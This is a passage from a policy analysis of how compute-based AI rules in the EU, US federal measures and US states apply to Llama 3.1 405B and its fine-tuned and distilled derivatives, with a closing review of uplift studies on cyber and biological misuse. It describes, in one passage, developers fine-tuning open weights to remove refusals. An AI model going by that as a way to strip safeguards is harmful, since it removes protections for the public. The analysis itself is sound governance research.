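Meta's cluster falls below the threshold at every rate, but at the highest rate only about 1,300 more H100s would have put it over. At the 16-bit rate, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold, so the choice of peak rate can quadruple the number of chips an owner may have before it must report. The 16-bit rate fits this model best, since Meta trained it in that format. The highest rate is hard to defend, because the order refers to capacity "for training AI" and developers rarely use this kind of sparsity to train large models.

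Meta may have passed the cluster trigger soon afterwards. In October 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. If those chips were in one data centre, they would have exceeded the trigger at the 8-bit rate. Meta would have needed about 101,000 of them to reach it at the 16-bit rate. The government would have learned from a report on that cluster where Meta could train a much larger model, but would have learned nothing about Llama 3.1 405B.

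### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It didn't name the companies, and their answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act. Meta may have had to answer because of its plans for larger models, even though Llama 3.1 405B was below the trigger.

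In September 2024, seven weeks after Meta released the model, the department proposed a regular reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had or planned within six months. The department would then have sent detailed questions on the order's three subjects and on other safety and national security matters, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

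The department kept the 10^26 figure but settled several points that the order had left open:

- A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as in the usual estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.
- Training includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training.
- The peak speed of a cluster is its speed "without sparsity", which rules out the highest rate for the H100.
- The network must be faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100, and the machines no longer have to be in a single data centre.

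The proposal still left unclear what counted as a single training run. It set the trigger at a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations and defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. A company could have argued that pre-training at 7×10^25 and later reinforcement learning at 5×10^25 were separate runs, and that neither needed reporting. The EU counts cumulative compute, so that argument wouldn't work there. The ambiguity makes no practical difference for Llama 3.1 405B.

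The proposal also shows that the federal trigger was meant to alert the government to the next generation of models. According to the Federal Register, 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, and the department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its model and cluster thresholds. The EU threshold was low enough to include some models already on the market, which is the main reason Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two.

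The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended both the instruction to require reports and the interim trigger. A note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the revocation.

### The export rule on model weights

The 10^26 figure outlasted the order in export controls. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The new category for weights, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The Commerce Department chose compute as the measure because it considered compute a reasonable proxy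 for performance.

A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to another country, with exceptions for companies based in listed allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also sets out detailed conditions for operators of approved data centres. They could not train a controlled model outside the listed countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there with up to 25% of the operations used for its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 2.5×10^25, about two thirds of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

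The weight controls did not cover open-weight models, whatever their size. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule "does not in any way inhibit the publication of model weights". The conditions for data centres similarly exempted "intentional publication". Llama 3.1 405B was therefore exempt both because its weights were already public and because its training compute was below the threshold.

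The export rule treated open weights in the opposite way from the EU. In the EU, a provider that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model keeps the full set of duties. Under the export rule, a company with a model trained on 2×10^26 operations would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to many foreign customers, but not to post them online for anyone to download. An export licence controls who receives something, which is pointless once everyone can have it, and the rule's main purpose was to stop rivals from obtaining secret weights. The rule therefore offered no protection against a dangerous open model.

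Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that officials would not enforce it and that a formal repeal would follow. Officials had still not repealed the rule in May 2026, when *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that it was legally in effect under a policy of non-enforcement.

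In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as part of new restrictions on chips and remote computing, and noted that the rule had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed category 4E091 for model weights on 19 November. The 10^26 threshold for exporting weights had been law for 22 months.

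Trump's June 2026 order selects models by their cyber capabilities and makes no direct use of training compute. The benchmarking process is classified, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers may voluntarily give agencies access to a selected model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the order expressly bars its use as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release.

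### California's vetoed bill

State legislators adopted the federal threshold while Biden's order was still in force. In August 2024 California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire independent auditors and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

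Llama 3.1 405B would not have been covered, because a model had to pass both the compute and cost tests and it was well below the compute threshold. It may have been close to the cost threshold. Its 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour and would pass $100 million at about $3.24 an hour. The bill used average cloud prices at the start of training, so the result of the cost test would have depended on prices that month.

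SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it as its developer. Below that threshold, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to it. The compute threshold equals almost 80% of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, while fine-tuning typically uses a tiny fraction of a model's original compute. The original developer would therefore have remained partly responsible for nearly every modified copy of a covered open model.

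This was central to Meta's opposition. The company argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing weights by making them liable for what other people did with their models. Legislators had partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but the duty of care still covered derivatives in other people's hands. The dispute over that duty, much like the one over the EU's duties for open models, was about whether a developer should answer for copies it can't supervise, given that it could have tested the model more thoroughly before release.

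The bill would not have applied to Llama 3.1 405B or to fine-tuned versions of it, because the fine-tuning clause covered only models fine-tuned from a covered model. Meta objected to how the bill would have affected its next, larger models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

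### The state laws that passed

The next California bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold despite Newsom's criticism but dropped most of the previous bill's other provisions. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure, with no shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or special duty of care for other people's copies of a model.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, which closes the gap in the federal proposal. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents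 to the state within 15 days.

The revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Such a company becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. Meta's 2025 revenue was about 400 times the revenue threshold, but that doesn't bring Llama 3.1 405B under the law.

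New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, identified large developers by how much they had spent on compute. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this with a revenue test like California's. From 1 January 2027, developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

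Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm's earlier note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Financial test | Covers Llama 3.1 405B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
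| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | No |

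Revenue is a crude measure of a developer's ability to comply. A new company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model with well over 10^26 operations before it has many customers. In California it would have only the lighter duties, while an established company with the same model would have all of them. A revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts, though.

### How a larger Meta model would change the position

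Meta already meets the revenue test, so the state laws' heavier duties would apply to it if it also met the compute threshold. The company would come under SB 53 as soon as it started training a model intended to exceed 10^26 operations, even if it later decided not to release the model.

Public information doesn't show whether Meta has done so. In April 2025 the company previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with about 2 trillion parameters that uses 288 billion of them for each token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the short formula gives about 5.2×10^25 FLOP. Behemoth would then have used about 40% more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, despite having about five times as many parameters, and would still be below the threshold.

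Assuming again 30 trillion training tokens, Muse Spark would exceed 10^26 FLOP in pre-training only if it used about 560 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as it would need to exceed the EU threshold. That number is large but possible. The state thresholds also count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a smaller model could exceed them.

SB 53 has no exception for open models, so publishing the weights of such a model wouldn't exempt Meta. The law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it secures weights, but only unreleased ones, so this one duty ends at publication, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

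Even then, Llama 3.1 405B would not be a frontier model under SB 53, because the law applies its definition to each model separately and a larger Meta model would not add to the 405B's total. To take the 405B from 4.5×10^25 FLOP to the 10^26 threshold, Meta would have to train it on roughly 23 trillion more tokens, which is more than it used the first time.

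## Who answers for fine-tuned and distilled versions

Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B's weights can train the model further and publish the result, and Meta's licence also lets people train separate models on its outputs. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a person becomes a provider with duties of their own, so the Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. Someone other than the original provider who changes a model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The best-known derivatives of the 405B used between 0.03% and a few per cent of that amount.

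### The one-third criterion

The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the one-third figure as an indicative criterion for such a change. For Llama 3.1 405B the threshold is

3.8×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP,

or about 5.2 trillion tokens of further training at full size. If the modifier starts from the cumulative total of up to 4.5×10^25 FLOP, as the annex seems to require for a systemic-risk model, the threshold rises to 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or about 6.2 trillion tokens.

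The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training the 405B on a given text takes about fifty times as many operations as training the 8B on it, so a fixed threshold would catch people who make fairly minor changes to large models. The relative threshold is equivalent to about 5 trillion tokens of training for each of the three Llama 3.1 models.

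The consultation draft was much stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives its threshold as about 3×10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 that the draft used to identify general-purpose models. For the 405B, the final threshold is about 4,000 times higher than that. However, Orrick lists the threshold as unchanged between the draft and the final text, which doesn't fit Mason Hayes & Curran's figure.

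A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it must use a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3×10^22, if it doesn't. People who modify the 405B can't use the fallback, because Meta published the figures needed to estimate its compute. This is better for them, since the fallback would let them train on only 1.4 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

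The fallback for undisclosed compute is stricter for models below the systemic-risk line. A third of the 70B's compute is about 2.1×10^24 FLOP, more than sixty times the fallback for a model of its class. If a similar model's compute were undisclosed, an ordinary fine-tune could therefore come close to making the fine-tuner a provider.

### What real derivatives used

| Model | Further training | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third threshold |
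|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B | 390 million tokens, four times over | 3.8×10^21 | 0.03% |
| Tülu 3 405B | About a million examples, then preference training and reinforcement learning | At most 7×10^22 | At most 0.6% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 56 billion tokens | 1.4×10^23 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B | 153 billion tokens, then reinforcement learning | 4.3×10^23, without supervised fine-tuning | 3.4% |

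The two Hermes models come from Nous Research, a US developer of open-weight models. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives 2,086 GPU-hours for the 405B version, which is only 7.4×10^21 FLOP even at the H100's full 16-bit speed. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, in which the model trained on a dataset of 19 billion tokens about three times. The data was mostly synthetic, and the compute used to generate it may count too. If a model as large as the 405B had generated all of it, that would add only about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, or ten times as much if the team had discarded nine out of ten samples.

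The Tülu figure is an upper limit. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, reports a 46-hour reinforcement learning run on 256 GPUs. If these were H100s running at peak speed, the run used 4.2×10^22 FLOP. The rest of the figure assumes that every training example was the maximum length, although most were less than half that.

Nvidia changed the 405B more radically. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the company trained substitutes that imitate the model's layers with less compute, then used an optimisation program to choose the best combination. This cut the model to 253 billion parameters. Nvidia then trained it on 65 billion tokens with a distillation objective and another 88 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training data, using about 2.3×10^23 FLOP in total. Reinforcement learning took another 140,000 H100-hours, or about 2×10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

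The estimate leaves out the search for the smaller design and the supervised fine-tuning, which used about 33 million examples. If every example had filled the 24,000-token training window, one pass through them would have taken 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Even with that added, the total would be about 13% of the threshold.

### What a modifier owes above the threshold

At least one company seems to have passed the threshold with a different model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total compute, according to a Cursor executive cited in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. For the later Composer 2.5,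 Handy AI's *Model Drop* puts Cursor's share at 85%, or seventeen times the threshold. Cursor's figures may include work that the Commission wouldn't count, but they are far above the threshold.

If someone did this with Llama 3.1 405B, the Commission would presume that the new version had high-impact capabilities because the original did. The modifier would have to notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the original provider, here Meta, may have to comply as well.

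The modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only the modification and its data. The guidelines don't state an equivalent limit for the Article 55 duties, and one would be hard to apply because testers can't evaluate a modification separately from the model that contains it.

Someone who passed the threshold by modifying the 405B in December 2026 would probably have duties immediately, eight months before Meta. In July 2025, before the final guidelines, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modified version of an older model should share that model's later deadline, because otherwise modifiers would have to document changes to a model that had no regulatory documentation itself. After the guidelines came out, DLA Piper concluded that new providers don't get the extra time. This seems right, because the guidelines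 apply the later deadline to a model's whole lifecycle but treat modification by outsiders separately.

### What stays with Meta below it

Modifying the 405B doesn't make Nous Research, the Allen Institute or Nvidia the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification stays below the threshold. They could still have duties under other parts of the Act, for example if they build the model into a high-risk system.

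Meta doesn't have to document other developers' changes to Llama 3.1 405B. It remains the provider of the original model, and its duty to assess that model's systemic risks includes foreseeable misuse of the weights. The European Commission justifies the threshold for modifications partly by saying that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it would change systemic risk. This implies that Meta should generally anticipate modifications below the threshold. A developer that publishes weights should expect someone to fine-tune them not to refuse requests, but it can't predict every dataset that others will use.

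Who counts as the modifier also depends on who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service while the developer keeps the weights, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier. Anyone who trains a downloaded copy of Llama is clearly the modifier, unless they are working on Meta's behalf.

The guidelines include no method for counting compute across a chain of modifications. Ten developers could each modify the previous one's version using a tenth of the original model's training compute, and none would exceed the one-third threshold. The final model would have had twice the training compute of the original, but only the original would have a provider.

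### Distillation by someone else

A developer that distils the 405B leaves Meta's training compute out of its own total but counts the generation of private synthetic data. At two operations per parameter for each token, a trillion tokens from the 405B cost about

2 × 405×10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 8×10^23 FLOP.

Generating the training tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes 2% of the compute Meta used to train it. Training a new 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 1.8×10^23 FLOP. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk.

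If the developer keeps only one generated token in ten, generation takes ten times as much compute and this total rises to 8.3×10^24 FLOP, close to the threshold. If it makes the synthetic data publicly accessible, the compute used for generation doesn't count and the total falls to 1.8×10^23. Tülu 3, for example, was trained on synthetic data that the Allen Institute published. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the model's roughly one million instruction examples came partly from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

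The count also depends on whether the developer starts from existing weights. If it fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on the same trillion tokens, the training takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP. That is a fifth of the threshold of 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which is one-third of the compute used to train the 8B originally. Generating the tokens took more than three times the threshold, but for a model without systemic risk the annex counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. The developer therefore doesn't become a provider under the one-third criterion.

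Reusing weights has the opposite effect in the cumulative count for systemic risk, because a developer must include the compute used to train any weights it builds on. Nvidia's 253B model started from the 405B's weights, so its total would include Meta's 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The total for a model trained only on text from the 405B would include none of that compute. Nvidia's total would matter only if Nvidia counted as a provider, which it probably doesn't under the one-third criterion.

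### Distillation by Meta

The rules are less clear when Meta distils one of its own models. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they define a model broadly and treat all of a provider's later development as work on the same model. On a literal reading, a small Llama that Meta distilled from the 405B would be the same model as the 405B and would share its systemic-risk status. An unrelated developer, however, could distil a nearly identical model, count about 10^24 FLOP and have no Article 55 duties.

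On a narrower reading, a small model trained from scratch has its own pre-training run and so its own lifecycle. The annex gives this reading some support because it excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This suggests the Commission didn't want a parent's total to carry over even when the two models are closely related.

Law firms haven't settled the matter. Orrick says that development by the original provider never creates a new model, which supports the broad reading. DLA Piper goes further and says that anyone who makes a distilled or compressed version must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. This is sensible for a compressed copy, which contains the original's weights at lower precision, but it conflicts with the annex for a distilled model.

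The narrow reading seems better for a small model trained from scratch, since the stricter class is meant for the most advanced models and a much smaller model may not be one of them. The broad reading makes more sense for a version that keeps most of the parent's weights, because a provider shouldn't be able to escape its duties by trimming and renaming a model.

The broad reading probably doesn't cover the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, because Meta pre-trained each of them separately. It is more likely to cover Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from a larger one. If Muse Glimmer counts as the same model as a parent with systemic risk, it can't qualify for the open-source exemption.

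### Small developers and cheap changes

The main argument for a high threshold is that it protects the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. Simmons & Simmons estimate that the EU probably has thousands of modified models, and give the example of a retailer that fine-tunes one for a customer chatbot. Most such companies couldn't assess systemic risk, and requiring them to try would produce a lot of paperwork about minor changes. By contrast, reaching the threshold for the 405B would cost about $18 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, and a company that can afford that can probably afford to comply.

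The objection is that risk can change at a much lower cost. Hermes 3's 2,086 GPU-hours would cost about $4,200 at the same price. Teknium and colleagues removed refusals from the training data and trained the model to follow instructions exactly, arguing that safeguards belong in the surrounding system. They started from Meta's pre-trained model, so they didn't have to undo the safety training in the Instruct version. Hermes 3 scored about as well as the Instruct version on several tests, including MMLU (85.0% against 86.1%), but clearly worse on MMLU-Pro. These scores show that a developer can change what a model will do while keeping much of its ability, though they don't measure how much Hermes 3 would help someone cause harm.

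Capabilities can also improve with little further training. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that Nvidia's smaller model, after about 2.3×10^23 FLOP of further training (less than 2% of the threshold), scored 80.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 69.6% for the 405B. In *Tulu 3*, the 405B version's mathematics score rose by more than five points after 25 steps of reinforcement learning, which took at most about a thousandth of the threshold.

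Fine-tuning that uses little compute can also make a model safer. The 70B version of Tülu 3 averaged 88.3% on six safety tests, against 76.5% for Meta's own version. The amount of compute doesn't show whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe, and at these levels it shows little about the size of the change.

The guidelines leave some room to treat developers as providers even if they modify a model with less than a third of its original training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes significant change as the core test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb. DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning materially change capabilities with far less compute than that, and thinks a developer who does this could become a provider. But the European Commission's FAQ tells developers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third. A spokesperson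 said much the same in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A small developer would have good reason to rely on those statements.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss an alternative in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They consider measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing either the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. They also consider proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. A capability profile alone could miss a model like Hermes 3, whose most important change was in what it refuses to do. Comparing answers would reveal the difference if the questions included harmful requests, but a small developer has no duty to run such tests unless it is already a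 provider.

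## Whether training compute predicts the risk of an open model

The case for using training compute to decide which AI models need oversight rests on four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. More capable models pose more risk.
3. A developer can know a model's compute before releasing it.
4. A fixed number of operations separates the models that matter from those that don't.

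Each premise is partly true of Llama 3.1 405B, but most hold less well for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's servers. High training compute is still a good reason to examine an open model before release, but low compute is much weaker evidence that the model is safe to publish.

### A filter or a measure of risk

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler, gives the most convincing defence of thresholds, but it calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to select a few models for closer examination. Because the measure is crude, it should trigger light or provisional duties, such as notification and testing, and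 the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU only to select which online platforms must assess their systemic risks.

Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A developer that uses less training compute gets a weaker model unless it improves its methods, but it might be able to lower a benchmark score on purpose without making the model much less useful. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

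In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Better data, distillation and new model designs improve performance without more training compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that a compute threshold written into law is likely to fail, and notes that neither the EU nor the US justified the threshold it chose. She proposes combining compute with other measures in an index of risk.

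Heim and Koessler reach a different conclusion from Hooker, but they agree with her that algorithmic progress weakens any fixed threshold. Their main objection is that she neglects the limited purpose thresholds are meant to serve. Neither side thinks a compute total can show how dangerous a model is. They still disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss and how much harm each miss would do. A missed model does more harm if it is open, because the developer can't withdraw it later, so a filter for open models has to miss fewer of them to be equally useful.

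### Whether more compute brings more capability

The Llama 3.1 family is a fairly clean test of the first premise because Meta trained the 70B and 405B models on about the same amount of text, but used about six times as much compute for the larger one. In the main comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the finished 405B scored higher than the finished 70B on all 16 benchmarks, by 3.8 points on average. The gap was widest on HumanEval, a coding test, at 8.5 points.

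These results understate the effect of compute because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller models in post-training. The base models' scores, from before that step, differ more. The table gives scores in per cent for the five benchmarks that Meta reports for both the base and post-trained models.

| Benchmark | 70B base | 405B base | Gap | 70B finished | 405B finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
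| MMLU | 79.3 | 85.2 | 5.9 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.8 | 61.6 | 7.8 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 89.0 | 5.3 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 1.7 |
| MATH | 41.4 | 53.8 | 12.4 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 5.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 92.9 | 96.1 | 3.2 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 2.1 |

Some of the narrowing comes from scores approaching 100%, and Meta didn't test the two stages in exactly the same way. But the gap on MATH halved while both models were still well short of 100%. Using a larger model to help post-train a smaller one can apparently make up for some of the compute the smaller one lacks.

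Within one family, then, more compute did produce a more capable model, though six times the compute bought only a few points on most tests. The relationship is much looser between models from different developers. In December 2024, five months after Meta released the 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives

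C ≈ 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the 405B's total. Hooker complains that compute rules don't specify how to count mixture-of-experts models. The formula counts each expert only for the tokens it processes, which is correct if the rule counts operations actually performed. Context extension and post-training took less than 5% of the GPU-hours, so including them would not bring the model near the threshold.

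DeepSeek compared the base models of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on 31 scored benchmarks under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead on 20, the 405B was ahead on five, and the two were within 0.3 points of each other on six. The 405B did better mainly at reading comprehension, and DeepSeek-V3 mainly at mathematics, code and Chinese.

These are a developer's tests of its own model, and the 405B scored lower on several of them than it had in Meta's own tests. The next table gives both companies' scores for the 405B base model.

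| Benchmark | 405B, tested by Meta | 405B, tested by DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, tested by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.2 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.6 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 85.9 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| DROP | 84.8 | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH | 53.8 | 49.0 | 61.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 beats the better of the 405B's two scores on all six tests, though only barely on GSM8K. Its lead on MMLU-Pro shrinks from almost 12 points to about three. So DeepSeek probably overstated the lead, but its model was at least as capable as the 405B on most of these tests and used less than a tenth of the training compute.

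Part of the difference reflects Meta's caution rather than progress made in those five months. Mixture-of-experts designs already existed when Meta chose a dense one to keep training stable. This is also a problem for a threshold, because two developers working at nearly the same time can need very different amounts of compute for similar results.

Also in December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, which it said approached the 405B's performance for some applications. Its 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens would again put pre-training compute at about 6×10^24 FLOP. Meta's statement is weaker evidence than a comparison of base models, but it also suggests that a model trained with less compute can come close to the 405B in some uses.

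Hooker gives earlier examples, most of which compare parameters instead of compute. In one, Falcon 180B performed clearly worse than Llama 3 8B. Parameter counts can mislead here because Meta trained its small models on unusually large amounts of text. This example still holds when measured by compute, since Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, roughly five times as much as Llama 3 8B used.

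Defenders of thresholds can still make a narrower claim. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't refute that, since a company with ten times the compute could use the same methods to build a better model. But after DeepSeek-V3, a training total of 3×10^24 FLOP no longer showed that a model was weaker than Llama 3.1 405B.

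### Whether more capability brings more risk

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports two studies in which Meta tested whether the 405B would help people do harm. Both were uplift studies, the standard method, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task, or one similar to it, with and without a model.

Meta's first study tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helps people carry out cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from inside the company, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. Each attempted one simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither group completed significantly more of the attack phases with the model.

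This study had no separate control group. Everyone worked first without the model and then with it, so practice should have improved the second attempt and made the model look more useful than it was. That makes the null result somewhat more convincing, unless the second challenge was harder than Meta intended. Meta gives no completion rates or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

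The second study covered chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two, with either low or moderate skill, spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success, across four stages from acquiring an agent to delivering it. The teams with Llama did not do significantly better than the control teams. This was true for the 70B and 405B models separately, and for each type of weapon.

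Meta says it did a power analysis to check that the study's sample was large enough, but it doesn't say how many people took part. The study also measured only written plans, not whether anyone could have carried them out. Meta doesn't mention testing a version of the model without its trained refusals, which is a more serious gap for an open model because a determined attacker would remove those first.

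The automated tests don't show risk rising steadily with compute either. In a code-execution test, the 405B carried out malicious instructions 10.4% of the time, against 3.8% for the 70B. But in simulated phishing conversations, the 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B in 14%, although another language model played the victim and a third judged the result. Working alone, neither model broke into a vulnerable machine, in 20 attempts by the 70B and 23 by the 405B.

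*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with newer models and real laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use the internet alone (76 people) or to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

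Four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with intermediate work. In the group with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures. Combining all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

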